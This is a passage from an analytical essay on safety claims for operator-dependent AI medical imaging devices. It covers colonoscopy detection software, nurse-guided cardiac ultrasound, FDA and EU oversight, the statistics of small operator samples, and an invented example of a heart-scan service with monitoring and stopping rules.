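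Even with the restriction, EndoVigilant's software made no significant difference to the number of adenomas found, The Hospitalist reported. The company stopped the trial because of an interim analysis, according to mayo.trials.co's *Study To Measure The Effect Of Use Of Artificial Intelligence*. GI Genius did turn out to help high detectors, whom its earlier evidence had left out. The veterans' study found gains at every level of ADR, and GI & Hepatology News reports that the Veterans Health Administration used the data in deciding to buy devices for all its facilities. But these results came five years after the authorization, so a hospital with high-detecting staff that bought the software in 2021 was extrapolating from evidence that excluded such staff.

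### The rules in late 2026

The FDA's requirements for these devices mostly concern testing and labelling before sale. None of the three device-specific rules requires the maker to track results by operator afterwards. Makers still have general duties to report serious device problems, but if an operator never brings a lesion into view, nobody is likely to recognize the miss as a device problem.

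Software updates can also make a device differ from the version that was originally studied. The FDA let Caption's maker improve its algorithm under a plan agreed in advance, with laboratory tests and limited clinical testing. A new version could therefore reach clinics without the maker repeating the study with nurses.

The FDA may issue more guidance. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Neither step by itself gives makers new duties.

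The European Union's AI Act classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight, as Elnaeem explains. The EU amended the law in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated this October). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives deadlines of December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Medical devices probably fall under the later date because EU law already regulates them as products. Under the existing Medical Device Regulation, makers must already consider the training and experience of intended users and monitor their devices after sale.

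Human oversight is a limited safeguard against poor capture. A doctor who checks the software's answer against the saved image can catch a misreading, but not a lesion that the operator left out of the picture.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends that anyone using AI first have basic competence in standard endoscopy (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025, position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). Of the experts who voted, 93% agreed. The statement rests on expert opinion, and Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study directly supports this requirement. They make no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence.

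This is consistent with the authorization of Caption Guidance for novices, because that software suggests how to move the probe, whereas CADe does not help with steering the endoscope or opening a fold. Someone who cannot do those things will not get much from CADe.

Mori and colleagues also recommend monitoring ADR before, during and after a hospital introduces AI. They suggest a period without the software to check unaided performance, and say a hospital may consider withdrawing the software if it has unwanted effects. That is closer to a stopping rule than anything in the three FDA authorizations, although it doesn't specify how large a decline in ADR should count as an unwanted effect.

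The World Endoscopy Organization's consensus panel wants developers to log every change to a model, since even small changes can alter performance, and wants a central register to follow each system through its life (Silva, 2025, *First global consensus sets rules for AI in endoscopy*). Hospitals would need such a log to tell whether a fall in detection came from the staff or from an update.

### Operators are a sample too

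Eight nurses scanned 240 patients for the Caption Guidance study. The number of nurses matters at least as much as the number of patients for a claim about nurses in general.

Suppose all eight performed well. If a share b of all such nurses would perform badly, the chance that eight nurses picked at random include none of them is (1 − b)⁸. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that the study cannot rule out at the usual 95% level:

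b = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

So up to 31% of nurses could still perform badly. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true share may be close to zero. It falls slowly as the number of operators rises:

| Operators tested, none performing badly | Share of all operators who could still perform badly (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even these limits are optimistic, because study nurses are not a random sample of all nurses. The Caption protocol also provided for replacing any nurse who left before finishing 30 scans, so the results describe nurses who stayed. Thirty scans are also not always enough to identify a poor performer. A nurse who fails with one patient in five still has about a 12% chance of succeeding with at least 27 of 30.

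The average success rate is also less certain than 240 scans suggest. Scans by the same nurse tend to resemble one another, since a nurse who has trouble with one view will probably have trouble with it again. If m is the number of scans per nurse and ρ is the correlation between scans by the same nurse, the equivalent number of independent scans is

effective number = total scans / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

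With 30 scans per nurse and an assumed correlation of 0.1, this is 240 / 3.9, or about 62.

The confidence intervals in the FDA's summary allow a rough check on that assumption, because they account for differences between clinicians as well as between patients. Nurses' scans were good enough to judge the size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein, in 57.5% of patients (41.5 to 73.5%). About 37 independent scans would give an interval that wide. For one of the easier parasternal views, 92.1% of clips were of diagnostic quality (87.9 to 96.3%), an interval that would take nearly 160 independent scans. The nurses therefore probably differed much more on the harder task, though part of the extra width may come from disagreement among the cardiologists who read the scans.

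Having each nurse do more scans hardly helps. At the same correlation of 0.1, 800 scans by eight nurses (100 each) are worth about 73 independent scans, while only 240 scans by 24 nurses (ten each) are worth about 126. A company on a fixed budget should therefore usually recruit more operators, even though it has to train them all.

Large studies in routine practice provide much stronger evidence about operators because they include more of them. The veterans' study had 269 endoscopists at the facilities with CADe, compared with six in the GI Genius trial.

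### A claim with its premises

A complete claim might look like the following invented example. A health service wants nurses to scan hearts with guidance software at clinics that have no sonographer. A second program flags patients whose ejection fraction is below 40%. The service makes this claim:

*Among adults with symptoms of possible heart failure, the service finds at least 85% of those with an ejection fraction below 40%, counting everyone examined.*

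| Premise | What the service states |
|---|---|
| Who captures the images | Clinic nurses with no previous ultrasound experience, who scan at least five patients a month |
| Training | One day of teaching, ten supervised scans, and a test on three patients of different builds |
| Evidence | 60 nurses scanned 20 patients each, and a sonographer also scanned every patient |
| How often capture fails | In 15% of patients, sick or healthy |
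| Accuracy on usable images | 94% sensitivity |
| What happens after a failure | The clinic books a full heart scan within two weeks, and 80% of patients attend |
| Tracking by operator | The clinic counts each nurse's failed captures, and a sonographer rescans a random sample of patients with normal results |
| What triggers a stop | A nurse stops scanning and retrains after 12 failures in 40 scans. The whole service pauses if attendance falls below 70% or the software changes without a new test |

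If u is the share of sick patients with a usable image, s is the sensitivity on those images and r is the share of the remaining sick patients who attend a full scan, then

sensitivity of the service = u × s + (1 − u) × r

This assumes that the full scan detects the disease. The result is 0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.80, or about 92%. If one patient in ten is sick, the study included only 120 sick patients, so the lower end of the 95% interval is about 87%, which is enough to support a claim of 85%. If attendance fell to 70%, the estimate would drop to 90% and its lower end to about 85%, leaving no margin even with the same nurses and software.

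The trigger for pausing an individual nurse, 12 failures in 40 scans, is a compromise between speed and accuracy. A nurse with the expected failure rate of 15% has about a 1% chance of reaching it, while a nurse whose true rate is 35% has about an 80% chance. But at five scans a month, 40 scans take eight months. A limit of five failures in ten scans would take only two months and produce about as few false alarms per check, but it would catch the weaker nurse only a quarter of the time. The clinic also has to allow for differences between patients, or it will pause nurses because they scan larger people.

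Failed captures are easy to count if the software reports them. Caption Interpretation, a later program for estimating ejection fraction, alerts the user when no clip is good enough, according to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220063)*. Sensitivity is much harder to track for each operator. A nurse's 40 patients would include about four sick ones, so a single miss would be weak evidence of low sensitivity.

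Rescanning some patients with normal results can reveal errors, and it discourages nurses from accepting poor images to keep their failure count low. But if 1% of normal results are wrong, a sonographer would have to repeat about 300 scans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The service can therefore use these checks to assess the nurses as a group, but rarely to assess an individual nurse.

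A safety claim for colonoscopy needs different premises because when an endoscopist leaves a fold unexposed, there is no failed capture to count. A hospital can track each endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR), but over 100 colonoscopies, chance alone can shift a 40% ADR by about ten percentage points either way. Measuring how much of the lining was exposed could help, and some systems already report the percentage inspected. However, Silva reports that the World Endoscopy Organization's panel wants developers to first show that such measures relate to missed lesions or later cancers.

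### Scoring a scan by how well a model performs on it

Expert checks are expensive, so an automatic score for every scan would make tracking by operator much easier. *Learning to learn skill assessment for fetal ultrasound scanning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a scan by how well a model performs its task on the images. Earlier methods used an expert's rating or the operator's years of experience, but operators with equal experience can differ in skill.

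Their system consists of two neural networks. The first outlines landmarks in ultrasound video of the fetal head. The second receives the same video and predicts how accurate the first network's outlines will be, and this prediction is the skill score. During training, the second network tries to reduce

(predicted score − actual performance of the first network)²

The first network gives more weight to clips with high scores. A sonographer needs only a few good frames to measure the head, so the researchers want the network to do especially well on those rather than equally well on every frame. They alternate between training the two networks.

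What counts as skill depends on how the developers measure the first network's performance. They can use the best frame in a clip, the average of all frames, or the average of the best few per cent. The best frame makes sense for measuring a head, because one good view is enough. An average might suit a fixed sweep better, since the software uses the whole video.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on scans of 176 women and report that the system can predict skill in this sense. But qualified sonographers did all the scans, and the clips came from the moments before they froze the picture for a head measurement. The data therefore include few of the mistakes a novice would make, so the study can't show whether the score would identify an unsafe operator.

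The score also depends on the patient. A skilled operator may get a low score for a woman who is hard to scan, so a fair comparison of operators needs many patients or some adjustment for their build. Lesions would pose a worse problem, because if the probe passes beside a breast lump, a detector may correctly find nothing in a clear picture of healthy tissue, and a score based on its performance could be excellent. In the invented heart service, such a score could give earlier warning than a count of failures, but the sonographer would still have to rescan some patients.

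### Objections

Human readers depend on operators too, so a critic could call these demands on software unfair. That dependence is a good reason to report failed captures in human services as well, and to compare software with people on images from the same operators.

Existing services control who captures the images through staffing rules. Elnaeem, for example, describes American accreditation standards that require ultrasound practices to employ certified sonographers. Software meant for novices removes that control, so its maker has to replace it. Human readers can also be more flexible than software. Stanford eye specialists were willing to interpret most of the photographs that IDx-DR had rejected.

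The second objection is that many patients would otherwise get no scan. In a remote clinic, an imperfect examination by a nurse may be far better than none, and a long list of conditions could delay it. The FDA similarly said that one benefit of Caption Guidance was making heart images available in places that previously could not obtain them.

This is a strong reason to accept lower accuracy, but a safety claim should still state what that accuracy is. Suppose that doctors without a scanner send half of their patients with a low ejection fraction to hospital because of their symptoms. A nurse's scan that finds 80% of patients with a low ejection fraction is a clear improvement. One that finds 45% and reassures the rest makes things worse, because some of those reassured would otherwise have gone to hospital. Without a figure for everyone examined, a clinic can't tell whether its scans help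 or harm patients overall.

A service could start with eight nurses rather than 60, acknowledge that up to 31% of nurses might perform badly, and have a sonographer check far more of the early scans.

A trial of the whole pathway, from capture to treatment, is the best single test, and no collection of separate accuracy figures can replace it. It compares how patients do with and without the service, so the result already includes failed captures, missed appointments and any change in the operators' behaviour. Separate premises might therefore seem unnecessary.

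A trial of the whole pathway, from image capture to final result, tests only one combination of operators, training and software, and its average result can look good even if a few operators do badly. A clinic that wants to rely on the result needs to know which of the trial's conditions it must reproduce. The IDx-DR trial covered the whole pathway, starting with novices taking the photographs, but Stanford's clinics did not use the trial's eye drops, and the software could grade a much smaller share of their visits.
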